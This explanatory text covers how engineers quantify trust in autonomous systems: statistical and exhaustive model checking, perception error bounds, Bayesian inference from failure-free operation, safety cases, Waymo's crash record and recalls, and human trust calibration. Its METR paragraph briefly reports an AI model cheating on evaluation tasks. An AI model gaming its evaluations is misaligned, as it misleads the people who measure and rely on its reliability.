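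Engineers can also check whether misses are independent by counting complete failures, meaning approaches to a box in which all five frames are misses. If the true miss rate is 30% and the frames are independent, the chance of at least one complete failure in ten approaches is only 2.4%, so seeing one would be strong evidence of dependence. At a miss rate of 65%, however, the chance is about 71%, so engineers need a good estimate of the miss rate before they can interpret the result.

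Recording more frames on the same approaches may not improve the estimate of the camera's detection rate. Suppose engineers record five frames on each of ten approaches, and the camera finds the box in 35 of the 50 frames. If the frames are independent tests, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 55% to 82%. If all five frames from an approach succeed or fail together, the engineers have only ten tests, seven of them successful, and the interval is about 35% to 93%.

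If engineers assume that misses are independent, they can calculate the chance of five misses by multiplication. Without that assumption, they can measure it directly, but they would need about 1,230 approaches to a box, none with five misses, to show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 0.24%.

### Exhaustive and statistical model checking

An exhaustive model checker works through every situation in the model. The simplest model is a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to the next. Let x(k) be the chance of a collision when a box is present, the camera has not found it, and k frames remain. Then x(0) = 1 and x(k) = 0.3 × x(k − 1). The chance of a collision is therefore 30% with one frame left, 9% with two, and 0.24% with five. A real checker solves similar equations for thousands of states.

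Sometimes engineers know what could happen next but not how likely it is. A Markov decision process represents these possibilities as choices, and the checker finds the choices that give the highest chance of failure. In an interval Markov decision process, each transition probability is known only within bounds, and the checker also finds the worst values within those bounds. At the crossing, it would use the worst-case miss rate of 65% for every frame and compute a 12% chance of failure.

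That worst case does not cover frames that fail together. The 65% limit applies to the camera's overall miss rate, but after one miss the chance of another could be 90% or 100%. Engineers have to include the cause in the model, for example by having separate states for thick and thin dust, each with its own miss rate. Otherwise, a checker can correctly calculate a worst case of 12% from the model when the true figure is 30%.

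Exhaustive checking becomes impractical as models grow. A vehicle with 100 possible positions, 20 speeds and 10 dust levels has 20,000 states, and ten such vehicles together have about 10⁴³. Statistical model checking simulates many random runs and counts failures instead of checking every state. *Statistical Model Checking of a Dynamic Vehicle Platoon* (Bernardeschi, Fagiolini and colleagues, 2026) applies it to convoys of coordinated vehicles because their complexity and randomness make traditional model checking difficult.

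The result is an estimate with a margin of error. As UPPAAL's *Confidence Intervals* explains, users of the UPPAAL checker set the margin, ε, and the acceptable risk, α, that the reported interval misses the true probability. A general formula for the number of runs needed is:

N = ln(2 ÷ α) ÷ (2ε²)

With both values at 0.05, this gives 738 runs. UPPAAL instead uses the Clopper-Pearson method and stops when the interval is narrow enough, which takes at most 411 runs for a probability near one half and as few as 72 for one near zero.

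These default settings are too coarse for rare collisions. After 72 runs without a collision, the interval would run from 0% to about 5%, which doesn't distinguish a 0.24% risk from no risk. Estimating the 0.24% to within 0.05 percentage points would take roughly 37,000 runs. If engineers only need to know whether the risk exceeds a limit, they can use a hypothesis test, which UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Statistical Queries* describes as needing fewer simulations.

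Simulation also requires a specific probability for every random event. Engineers can run the crossing model at a miss rate of 65% because that value obviously makes collisions most likely. In a larger model, they may not know which combination of values is worst.

### Confidence in the checker as a measure of trust

In *Quantifying Trust In Autonomous System Under Uncertainties*, Dutta, Guo and Jin (2016) applied statistical model checking to a car's adaptive cruise control under sensor spoofing. They first identified the car's safe states with a set-membership estimation algorithm designed to distinguish an attacker's false signals from other disturbances. They then modelled the system as a network of priced timed automata, which are state diagrams with clocks and running costs, and checked whether it met its safety requirements with a specified probability. They used the checker's confidence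 results to quantify trust in the system.

The estimator limits how far a false reading can distort the car's estimates, and the checker tests whether the remaining errors lead to unsafe driving. But the confidence level of a statistical result is a poor measure of trust on its own. For a car that crashes in half of all runs, a checker might report a crash probability of 45% to 55% with 95% confidence. It could report the same confidence for a car that almost never crashes. Running more simulations can raise the confidence without making the car safer.

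The confidence also covers only the error from running a limited number of simulations. If the model's attacker sends random false distances but a real attacker makes them drift slowly, the checker may report high confidence in a result for the wrong attack. Reporting the upper limit on the crash probability, with its confidence level and the attacks it covers, would be more useful.

### Error rates that change with distance

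A camera usually misses distant objects more often than nearby ones, so engineers can divide the distance into bins and measure a separate miss rate for each. According to *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method by Badithela and colleagues treated these measured rates as exact. Păsăreanu and colleagues' 2023 study of an aircraft that taxis using a camera and a neural network added confidence intervals but did not allow for a rate that changes within a bin.

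When the detection rate varies within a distance bin, a confidence interval for the bin's average can be misleading even with plenty of data. In one of Cleaveland and colleagues' tests, a simulated detector finds an obstacle 62% of the time at 30 metres and 38% of the time at 40 metres. With enough images from across that range, an interval for the average might run from 48% to 52%, which overstates the detection rate at 40 metres and understates it at 30 metres.

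Cleaveland and colleagues deal with this in three steps:

1. They divide the possible states, such as distances to an obstacle, into bins.
2. They calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection rate in each bin. To be 95% sure that all the intervals are right, they divide the 5% risk among the bins, so with 40 bins each interval needs a confidence level of 99.875%.
3. They fit a smooth curve to all the data, and widen each interval at both ends by the amount the curve changes within the bin.

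In the example, the curve changes by about 24 percentage points between 30 and 40 metres, so the interval widens from 48%–52% to 24%–76%. The wider interval contains every true rate in the bin but is about twice as wide as it needs to be. Smaller bins need less widening but contain fewer images, so the intervals from the second step are wider.

The researchers prove that the checker's range contains the system's true safety probability with the chosen confidence, provided the controller and motion are also modelled conservatively. The proof assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much within each bin as the true detection rate does. They report that this assumption largely held in their tests and leave a theoretical study of it for later.

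One test of the method used an emergency braking system in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a version of the YOLO11 object detector. The car braked only when the detector found a stationary car ahead. Five hundred drives towards the obstacle provided 181,000 data points for measuring the detector's errors. The complete braking system was then run 500 times from 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of those runs, which gives a 95% range of 62% to 70% for the true crash rate.

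For every bin width tested, the method's range for the safety probability contained the range measured in these runs. Without the widening step, it did so only with small bins, and the method that treated measured rates as exact never did. Using only the statistical uncertainty of the fitted curve also failed with small bins. The test supports the method's calculation of risk, but the braking system itself was plainly unsafe.

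The intervals also treat the images as independent, although each run supplied about 362 of them. A bin 5 metres wide would contain roughly 4,300 images, with about nine similar ones from each of 500 runs. For a detection rate near one half, the 95% margin is about 1.5 percentage points with 4,300 independent images and about 4.4 with 500. The widening step may have compensated for some of this difference in the CARLA test.

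### Checking the model in a new environment

A model built in one warehouse may not describe another, where the dust or lighting could differ. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) adds a test of whether the model still fits. Peper, Miao and colleagues observe that researchers had not studied how a change in the images affects the earlier perception models, including those in the taxiing study and in Cleaveland and colleagues' method.

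In the first stage, the researchers build an interval Markov decision process. They divide the system's possible states into small tiles, place the system in each tile many times, and record its perception network's outputs. They calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for how often each output occurs in each tile. They then use the known controller and equations of motion to work out which tiles the system could reach next.

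In the second stage, a model checker calculates the lowest chance of success that the intervals allow. The third stage collects data from the new environment. For each tile, the method starts with a flat Dirichlet distribution over the possible error rates and updates it with the new counts. It then draws many sets of rates from this distribution and records the share that lies inside the original intervals.

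The guarantees use three quantities:

- α is the accepted risk that the original data produced intervals that miss the true rates.
- β is the highest chance of failure that the intervals allow.
- γ is the probability, given the new data, that the new environment lies outside the model.

In the original environment, the engineers can be at least 1 − α confident that the system succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − β. In a new environment, the same success rate holds with probability 1 − γ. For example, if β is 1% and γ is 10%, there is a 90% chance that the system succeeds at least 99% of the time. Even if it always failed outside the model, its average success rate would be at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. Keeping β and γ separate is more useful than combining them because engineers reduce them in different ways. They can lower β with a better system or more precise intervals, but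 lowering γ takes a model that fits the new environment or more data from it.

Suppose engineers build two models for the crossing, one from the ten dust trials and another from 1,000 trials in which the camera found the box 700 times. They then move the vehicle to a second dusty warehouse, where its camera finds the box in 12 of 20 trials.

| Original trials | Detection rates in the model | Worst chance of missing in all five independent frames | Probability that the new warehouse fits |
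|---|---|---|---|
| 7 finds in 10 | 35% to 93% | 12% | 99% |
| 700 finds in 1,000 | 67% to 73% | 0.4% | 14% |

The model with less data almost certainly covers the new warehouse, but only because it allows nearly anything. The more precise model gives a much better safety figure, but that figure may not apply to the new warehouse. Peper and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied α, since a smaller α widens the intervals.

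A low probability of fit does not prove that the environment has changed. If the camera had found the box in 14 of the 20 trials, the original rate, the more precise model would still have only a 24% chance of fitting, because 20 trials are too few to confirm such a narrow range. Rejecting a badly wrong model takes much less data. If engineers had modelled the camera in clear air with a detection rate of 97% to 99%, the ten dust trials would reduce the probability of a fit to about 0.02%.

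### Results on two simulated systems

Peper and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated agent that moves across a square area towards a target. It knows its own position but receives noisy estimates of the target's. It must get within 2 units of the target in under 100 steps without hitting a barrier. The model has 576 tiles, with 200 estimates collected in each, and took about two minutes to build. With α set to 0.05, the guaranteed chance of success was 69% from the far corner and 84% from a point much closer to the target.

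These guarantees are very conservative, given that the agent succeeded in every measured run when its environment had not changed. The model included every movement seen in the real system, but only about a fifth of the movements it allowed out of each tile were actually seen there.

The guarantee also depended heavily on the size of the tiles.

| Tile width | Guaranteed success | Fit with the environment |
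|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.6% | 0.464 |
| 0.8 | 6.7% | 0.450 |
| 0.75 | 69.5% | 0.314 |
| 0.5 | 99.98% | 0.406 |

All four guarantees were for the same system. Larger tiles group together states that lead to different outcomes, and the checker must assume the worst outcome. A low guarantee may therefore reflect a crude model rather than a dangerous system. The main results also used tiles 0.5 wide, but their guarantees were only 69% to 84%, perhaps because the noise settings or starting positions differed.

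To test the third stage, the researchers added a constant error to the agent's estimates of the target's position. In four datasets without this error, the fit was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments with errors of 2.45 to 3.00 units, the fit was zero, and the success rate fell from about 51% at the smallest error to under 3% at the largest.

This was an easy test, since counting failures would also have identified every changed environment. The researchers left out errors between 0 and 2.45 units because they couldn't conclusively label those environments as inside or outside the model. In practice, a change that reduces success from 100% to 90% could be more dangerous, because engineers may not notice it without a test like this.

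The second system was Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. A neural network estimates the car's position from a noisy image, while the controller receives the car's exact speed. The model has 1,008 tiles, with 100 observations in each, and took about five minutes to build. The checker guaranteed a 99.91% chance of reaching the top within 200 steps from each of two reported states.

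In both states, however, the car was already well up the final slope and at or near its top speed. The result therefore provides little information about the harder part of the task, which starts near the bottom of the valley. The validation data also had the same level of image noise as the original data, so this experiment did not test whether the method could detect a new environment.

### Why the median does not give a guarantee

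The third stage produces a separate fit for each tile, but the guarantee needs a single γ for the whole model. Peper and colleagues use the median fit, so at least half of the tiles have a fit at or above the reported figure. They prefer it to the minimum because a tile with little new data can have a very low fit even when the rest of the model is sound. The median also separated changed from unchanged environments perfectly in their test.

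The formal guarantee, however, requires the new environment to lie inside the model's intervals in every tile. Suppose a new lamp prevents the vehicle's camera from ever finding a box at 3.1 metres, but the camera works as before at its other four distances, each with a fit of 0.95. The fit at 3.1 metres is almost zero, while the median is still 0.95. If dust hides the box in the first four frames, the vehicle will also miss it in the last one, at 3.1 metres.

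The minimum would reveal this problem, but it isn't safe to use in the guarantee either. If all 576 tiles had a fit of 0.99 and their uncertainties were independent, the probability that every tile fits would be 0.99⁵⁷⁶, or about 0.3%. To be 95% sure that the whole model fits, the engineers would need a fit of about 0.9999 in each tile.

The first stage has a similar problem with α. The published algorithm divides the risk among the possible reports in a tile but not among the tiles, so at α = 0.05, up to about 29 of the 576 tiles could have a wrong interval on average. Cleaveland and colleagues avoid this by dividing the risk among all their bins.

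The median is still useful for detecting broad changes in an environment. For a guarantee, engineers could focus on the tiles that most affect the safety result, such as those just before the last point where the vehicle can brake. Peper and colleagues suggest a version of this for future work that focuses validation on the states the system is most likely to pass through.

### What the methods leave out

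| Method | Limited data | Error rates that change within a bin | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing study | Yes | No | No |
| Cleaveland and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Peper and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |

An engineer could combine the two newer methods by widening the intervals to allow for changes within each tile and then testing them in the new environment. But Peper and colleagues' model draws new random conditions at every step, so a plume of dust in the model can vanish between one frame and the next. The combined method would therefore still not account for failures that are correlated across frames.

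Including the dust in the model would fix this, but it would require much more data. Peper and colleagues already name scale as the most obvious limit of their method, and both of their systems have only two state variables. Adding ten levels of dust would increase the number of tiles from 576 to 5,760, and collecting 200 estimates in each would take more than a million observations. Engineers would also have to measure how quickly the dust changes, which requires recording whole approaches rather than separate images.

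## Updating trust from operating experience

Once the warehouse vehicle is in service, each approach to the crossing adds to the evidence about its safety. However, a run of safe approaches is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a vehicle that collides only rarely will usually have a clean record too.

### What failure-free operation proves

Suppose the vehicle makes 1,000 approaches without a collision. If the approaches are independent and each has a probability p of collision, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^1000, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. A higher p would make a clean record even less likely, so engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below 0.3%. After n approaches without a collision, the bound is roughly 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

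A collision rate of 0.3% is not very safe, because it would give a 14% chance of at least one collision in the next shift of 50 approaches and a 95% chance in the next 1,000. If the vehicle crosses only when the camera and radar both report "clear", and their errors are independent, it hits a box on 0.15% of approaches in dust. It would still have a 22% chance of completing 1,000 such approaches without a collision. Showing that the rate is below 0.15% would take about 2,000 collision-free approaches.

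A box blocks the crossing in only 5% of those approaches, so most of them would not test whether the vehicle can find one. In 1,000 approaches the vehicle would meet about 50 boxes, and avoiding all 50 would show only that it hits fewer than about 6% of the boxes it meets.

The approaches may not be independent either. If dust makes all 50 approaches in a shift succeed or fail together, 1,000 approaches amount to only 20 independent tests, and the upper bound on the collision rate rises from 0.3% to 14%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) treats this dependence as another unknown, the chance that one failure directly follows another.

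Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, calculated as ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Reported injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so showing the same for injuries would take about 4 million miles without one.

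Measuring the death rate takes far longer than bounding it. To estimate it to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. The safer the cars are, the longer it takes. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot demonstrate safety by test driving alone, so they need other kinds of evidence.

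### The least favourable prior

An assessor usually knows something about a vehicle before it enters service, for example from simulations or checks on its fallback controller. Bayes' rule can combine this knowledge with the driving record, but it requires a complete prior, which strongly affects the result when the record contains few or no failures.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of what the assessor believes. It then uses the prior that gives the least confidence in the claim being assessed, out of all those that fit the statement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to self-driving cars. The assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal, ε. They want to support the claim that the rate is below a less demanding limit, p.

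With a clean record, the least favourable prior places all of θ exactly at ε, the rate within the goal that the record supports least. It places the rest just above p, because of all the rates that would make the claim false, those are the hardest for a clean record to rule out. It places nothing between ε and p, where it would count in the claim's favour. After n clean runs, the probability that the claim is true is at least:

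θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose the goal at the crossing is a collision rate of 0.03% per approach, and the claim is that the rate is below 0.3%. In Zhao and colleagues' road example, the goal is a death rate one-hundredth that of human drivers, and the claim is that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. The formula gives the following requirements for 95% confidence in each claim.

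| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Clean approaches at the crossing | Miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 280 | 69 million |
| 50% | 1,090 | 273 million |
| 10% | 1,900 | 476 million |
| Simple bound, without a prior | 1,000 | 275 million |

The conservative method can therefore require less driving than the simple bound, but the two 95% figures mean different things. In the Bayesian calculation, 95% is the probability that the claim is true, while in the simple bound it describes how reliably the test would expose a system that fails more often than the limit.

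The method needs less operating evidence because it starts from the assessor's prior confidence, which it takes as given. An assessor who starts at 90% needs the record only to raise their confidence to 95%. If the 90% was too high, the conclusion will also be overconfident. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence on how often similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of safety faults. They expect the best support for it to come from simple safety subsystems that do not rely on machine learning.

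A single failure can undo the advantage of prior confidence. If the vehicle hits one box, the simple bound requires about 1,600 approaches instead of 1,000 to support the same claim. With 90% prior confidence and a lowest credible rate of one collision in a million approaches, the conservative method requires about 2,900 instead of 280. This is because the least favourable prior now places that 90% on a nearly perfect vehicle, which would almost never have had the collision. For road driving, Zhao and colleagues calculate that with 43 deaths in the record, it would take 79 billion miles to support the claim that a vehicle is 20% safer than human drivers, compared with about 5 billion in the RAND analysis.

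### When the software, the city or the log changes

These calculations assume that the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same. Zhao and colleagues also consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and then moves to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs no further driving. If they are 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million.

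The second city needs more miles than the first because the assessor started with 90% confidence that the car met its goal in the first city, but has only a comparison for the second. A new version of the software raises the same problem, so a fleet that frequently updates its software cannot simply add up its miles across versions.

The log also has to contain enough detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe a monitor that makes 50,000 decisions about whether to intervene in a car's driving. It intervenes needlessly twice and misses two hazards. If the log recorded only that there were four failures, an assessor would not know how many were dangerous. They show that even a deliberately cautious reading of such a log can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

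Sorting the failures into types can be difficult. If the monitor lets the car continue, engineers can often see from later data whether that was right. If it brakes and nothing happens, they cannot tell from the safe outcome alone whether braking was necessary. They have to simulate what would have happened if the car had not braked, and their answer depends on the simulation's accuracy.

### Safety cases and their indicators

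A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. At the crossing, its main claim might be that the vehicle can cross alone in dust with less than a 0.3% chance of a collision per approach. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the sensors together find at least 95% of boxes and that the vehicle can stop within 3.1 metres. Each of these claims needs evidence, and the safety case must also include its assumptions, such as the 5% base rate of boxes.

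Good evidence can still be weak support for a claim, for instance if the dust trials used the wrong kind of dust. Herd and colleagues therefore attach a separate opinion to each step from evidence to claim. They also let engineers keep a claim conditional on its assumptions, so that confidence in "safe if boxes are rare" is not treated as confidence in "safe" further up the argument.

A safety performance indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to one claim in a safety case. The idea comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. For the stopping claim, staff could measure how far from a box the vehicle stops, and count any stop within half a metre as a violation. A violation is evidence against the claim even if nobody was hurt.

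Lagging indicators measure outcomes such as collisions, and leading indicators measure earlier signs of trouble such as late braking. Leading indicators are valuable because they usually provide data much sooner. If a vehicle brakes late 100 times for every collision, engineers will probably learn about the problem long before it hits anything. They still have to show that late braking is connected to collisions, or they may spend time fixing something harmless.

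Engineers can use indicators and ordinary probability to update a safety case. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) does this for a machine-learning system that guides a taxiing aircraft. In one example, operators relax a safeguard so that it switches off the learned perception only after a larger deviation from the correct position. Denney and Pai still count failures against the original, stricter limit, because the relaxed limit would make the record look better without making the aircraft safer. After the change, the overall risk category stays the same, but a finer measure shows that the risk is rising.

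### Penalising a violation at once

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues update a safety case with subjective opinions. For their claim about a traffic-cone detector, 2,334 detections and 106 misses give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001.

In a driving simulator, they then check every camera frame. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Each group of ten frames forms a window with its own opinion. If two of the ten frames are violations, the opinion is:

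- belief: 8 ÷ (8 + 2 + 2) = 0.67
- disbelief: 2 ÷ 12 = 0.17
- uncertainty: 2 ÷ 12 = 0.17

A window without violations gives (0.83, 0, 0.17).

Adding the window's counts to the test results would lower belief only from 0.956 to 0.955, because ten frames carry little weight beside more than 2,400 cones. After combining the two opinions, the researchers therefore apply an operator that moves some of the belief to disbelief, by an amount that depends on the evidence of violations, and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. In their simulations, belief drops immediately when violations occur and then recovers slowly.

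The result is no longer a probability, because the rule counts each violation twice, once when it combines the opinions and again as a penalty, whereas Bayes' rule would count it once. A belief of 0.9 after several penalties therefore does not mean that the claim has a 90% chance of being true, and the warehouse vehicle could not use this number to decide whether the risk of a collision is above 2%.

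Herd, Heinemann and colleagues deliberately depart from Bayes' rule. They argue that a violation calls for prompt action, whereas a window without violations is only weak evidence that builds up gradually. A fleet manager could respond to a drop in belief by adding human supervision or starting an investigation, and could avoid overreacting by waiting until the drop had lasted for a minimum time. They also value the resulting record because an auditor can use it to trace how each violation affected each claim.

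This is a good case for using the figure as an alarm, but a Bayesian model can also respond quickly if it allows for changes in the detector. Suppose violations occur in 1% of frames when the detector is working normally and in 30% when it is degraded, and there is a 1% chance that it is degraded at the start of a window. If the frames are independent, two violations in ten frames raise that chance to about 36%. The vehicle can use this probability in its decisions, but engineers must also supply the two violation rates and the initial chance of degradation.

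The choice of indicator can make a detector look more reliable than it is. The cone-detector procedure counts a frame without any cones as a success, so driving along an empty road would raise confidence in the detector. A detector that missed one cone in three in every frame would also have a perfect record, because it would never miss half the cones in a frame. At the crossing, staff could avoid counting empty scenes as successes by including only approaches with a box, but that would leave about 50 observations from every 1,000 approaches. They would also need another way to learn that a box was there, because in operation nobody has the simulator's complete record of the scene.

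### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driverless taxis have a strong safety record, but they have also failed in new ways. By the end of June 2026, they had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance, regardless of fault, and in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

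Waymo puts the second reduction at 55 crashes, which implies about three serious crashes where the human benchmark predicts about 58. Chance cannot plausibly explain that gap, since the 95% range for the expected number is about 0.6 to 8.8 when three crashes are observed. The distance driven is still too short to draw the same conclusion about deaths alone. At the 2013 national rate, about three people would die in 270 million miles, and even driving that far without a death would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles.

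These are the company's own calculations, although Quartz (2026) reports that the research was peer-reviewed and includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than human drivers'. Austin accounts for only 8% of the miles in Waymo's latest figures, so a poor result there would have little effect on the total.

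### Recalls and the freeway suspension

Over the same period, Waymo has repeatedly recalled its cars to correct their software. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describe four of these recalls. Chen's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (2026) reports the latest.

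| Recall | Problem | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Minor crashes into obstacles in the road | More than 1,200 |
| December 2025 | Passing school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing | About 3,000 |
| May 2026 | Driving into flooded roads | About 3,800 |
| June 2026 | Failing to recognise ramp closures and construction zones | Nearly 3,900 |
| November 2026 | Driving into closed freeway lanes | Not stated |

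Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026 because of a problem with construction zones. It resumed them in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

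California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It found that their repeated incursions into active construction zones posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then suspended commercial freeway rides in all its markets. The company replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. The DMV pointed out that they happened after Waymo had made corrections in response to similar incidents in May.

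The DMV and Waymo can both be right because they are measuring different things. Driving into a closed work zone without hitting anyone does not raise the crash rate, but it contradicts a claim that any safety case for freeway driving would need. The DMV in effect acted on a leading indicator, whereas Waymo cited the crash rate, which would not have reflected the problem until a car hit a worker.

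Even if such incursions caused crashes, the average might hardly change. Suppose one mile in 1,000 runs through a work zone, and the injury-crash rate there is 50 times the rate elsewhere. The overall rate would rise by only 5%, and a fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would still have 81% fewer. The average is a fair guide to the risk for a typical passenger, but not for the road workers, who bear most of the increase.

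The record also comes largely from conditions other than freeway work zones. In an edition of its safety data from earlier in 2026, Waymo compared its crashes with human benchmarks for surface streets. Its cars began carrying passengers on California's freeways only in November 2025. Millions of miles on city streets are relevant to freeway work zones only to the extent that someone can show the two make similar demands on the car, as in Zhao and colleagues' example of the second city.

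When a distracted driver misses a closure, most other drivers usually notice it, but cars with the same software may all make the same mistake, as the three on Route 101 did. Engineers should therefore count those three cars as closer to one failure than three when they estimate how often the software misreads a closure, but as three when they estimate the danger to the workers.

Growth makes a fleet's safety harder for the public to judge. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles was falling. A larger fleet also encounters rare situations more often. If the software mishandles a certain kind of road closure that occurs once every 5 million miles of driving, a fleet that drives a million miles a year probably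 won't encounter one for years, while a fleet that drives 100 million will encounter about 20 a year.

Waymo needs evidence from freeway closures to show that a correction works, because driving on open freeway doesn't test it. If its cars encountered about 300 closures without entering any, Waymo could conclude with 95% confidence that they enter fewer than one in 100. Waymo is continuing test drives with a specialist behind the wheel, which could provide these encounters with less danger to workers.

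Two experts who had disagreed about Waymo's blackout in San Francisco both saw some good in the suspension. Philip Koopman called the firmer regulation "a good thing because these are concerning incidents", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). William Riggs maintained that the data show driverless cars are safer than human drivers, but said that they often fail to understand context. The evidence so far seems to justify trust in Waymo's cars on the mapped city streets where they have driven most, but it does not yet justify the same trust around freeway work zones.

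### Reliability of software agents

METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the reliability of software agents by their time horizon, the length of task they complete with a given probability. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimates Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about an hour for 50% reliability but only about 15 minutes for 80%. Even 80% is low for unsupervised work, since an agent would complete five such tasks in a row only about a third of the time. Showing 99% reliability would take about 300 tasks of similar length without a failure. The result also depends on what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

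## Matching people's reliance to the system's reliability

The people in charge of a vehicle can misjudge its reliability even when engineers have measured it well. A supervisor may trust the warehouse vehicle too much and stop watching a dusty crossing, or trust it too little and keep overriding it when it is right.

### Appropriate trust, over-trust and under-trust

In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 65 papers and found several competing definitions of appropriate trust. They define it as a match between how trustworthy a person believes a system is and how trustworthy it actually is. A person over-trusts a system by overestimating its trustworthiness and under-trusts it by underestimating its trustworthiness.

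Suppose the supervisor has watched the vehicle make 20 runs through the crossing. It did the right thing on 18 of them and stopped for a box that wasn't there on the other two. With the flat Beta(1, 1) prior, these results give a Beta(19, 3) posterior, so the vehicle's expected reliability is 19 ÷ 22, or 0.86. If the supervisor puts the chance of a good run at 0.60, they under-trust the vehicle by 0.26.

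The size of the gap is uncertain after only 20 runs. There is a 95% probability that the true reliability is between about 0.70 and 0.97, which would put the gap between about 0.10 and 0.37. But there is only about a 0.2% chance that the true reliability is 0.60 or lower, so the supervisor is almost certainly too pessimistic if future runs resemble the first 20.

Whether the supervisor should rely on the vehicle depends on both the gap and how serious each kind of failure is. If both failures had been collisions, the expected reliability would still be 0.86, but the chance of a collision would be far above the 2% threshold for stopping.

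Trust can also be right on average but wrong in each condition. The camera finds 98% of boxes in clear air and about 70% in dust. If half of the boxes are in dust, a supervisor who always expects it to find 84% is right on average. But they over-trust the camera by 14 points in dust, where mistakes are most likely, and under-trust it by 14 points in clear air.

Mehrotra and colleagues also describe warranted trust, which is trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. A supervisor might happen to arrive at 0.86 because the vehicle looks new and well made. That trust would be appropriate but not warranted, and it would not drop if the camera began to fail.

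### Measuring a person's trust

Researchers most often measure trust by asking people how much they trust the system. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) used four questions devised by Bonnie Muir, including how far people can count on the robot to do its job, and averaged the answers into a rating from 1 to 7. Such a rating is hard to compare with a system's measured reliability, because nobody has established that, for example, 5 out of 7 corresponds to a 71% chance of success.

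Researchers can watch what people do instead of asking them. In the review by Mehrotra and colleagues, about 40% of the papers used people's own reports, 26% used behaviour and 20% used both. The usual behavioural measure is how often people accept the system's correct answers and reject its wrong ones.

Scoring supervisors by how often they are right to accept or override a decision can hide over-reliance. Suppose a vehicle makes 20 decisions, 18 of them good. One supervisor accepts all 20. Another overrides both bad decisions but also two good ones. Both are right 18 times and score 90%, although the first did not distinguish good decisions from bad ones.

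Some researchers use signals from the body to estimate trust. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) describes work by Hu and colleagues, who classified people as trusting or distrusting from their brain activity and skin conductance. Lu and Sarter used eye-tracking measures, including how long people's eyes rested on one spot and how far their gaze travelled. These methods avoid interrupting people with questions, but the sensors can be intrusive and their readings noisy.

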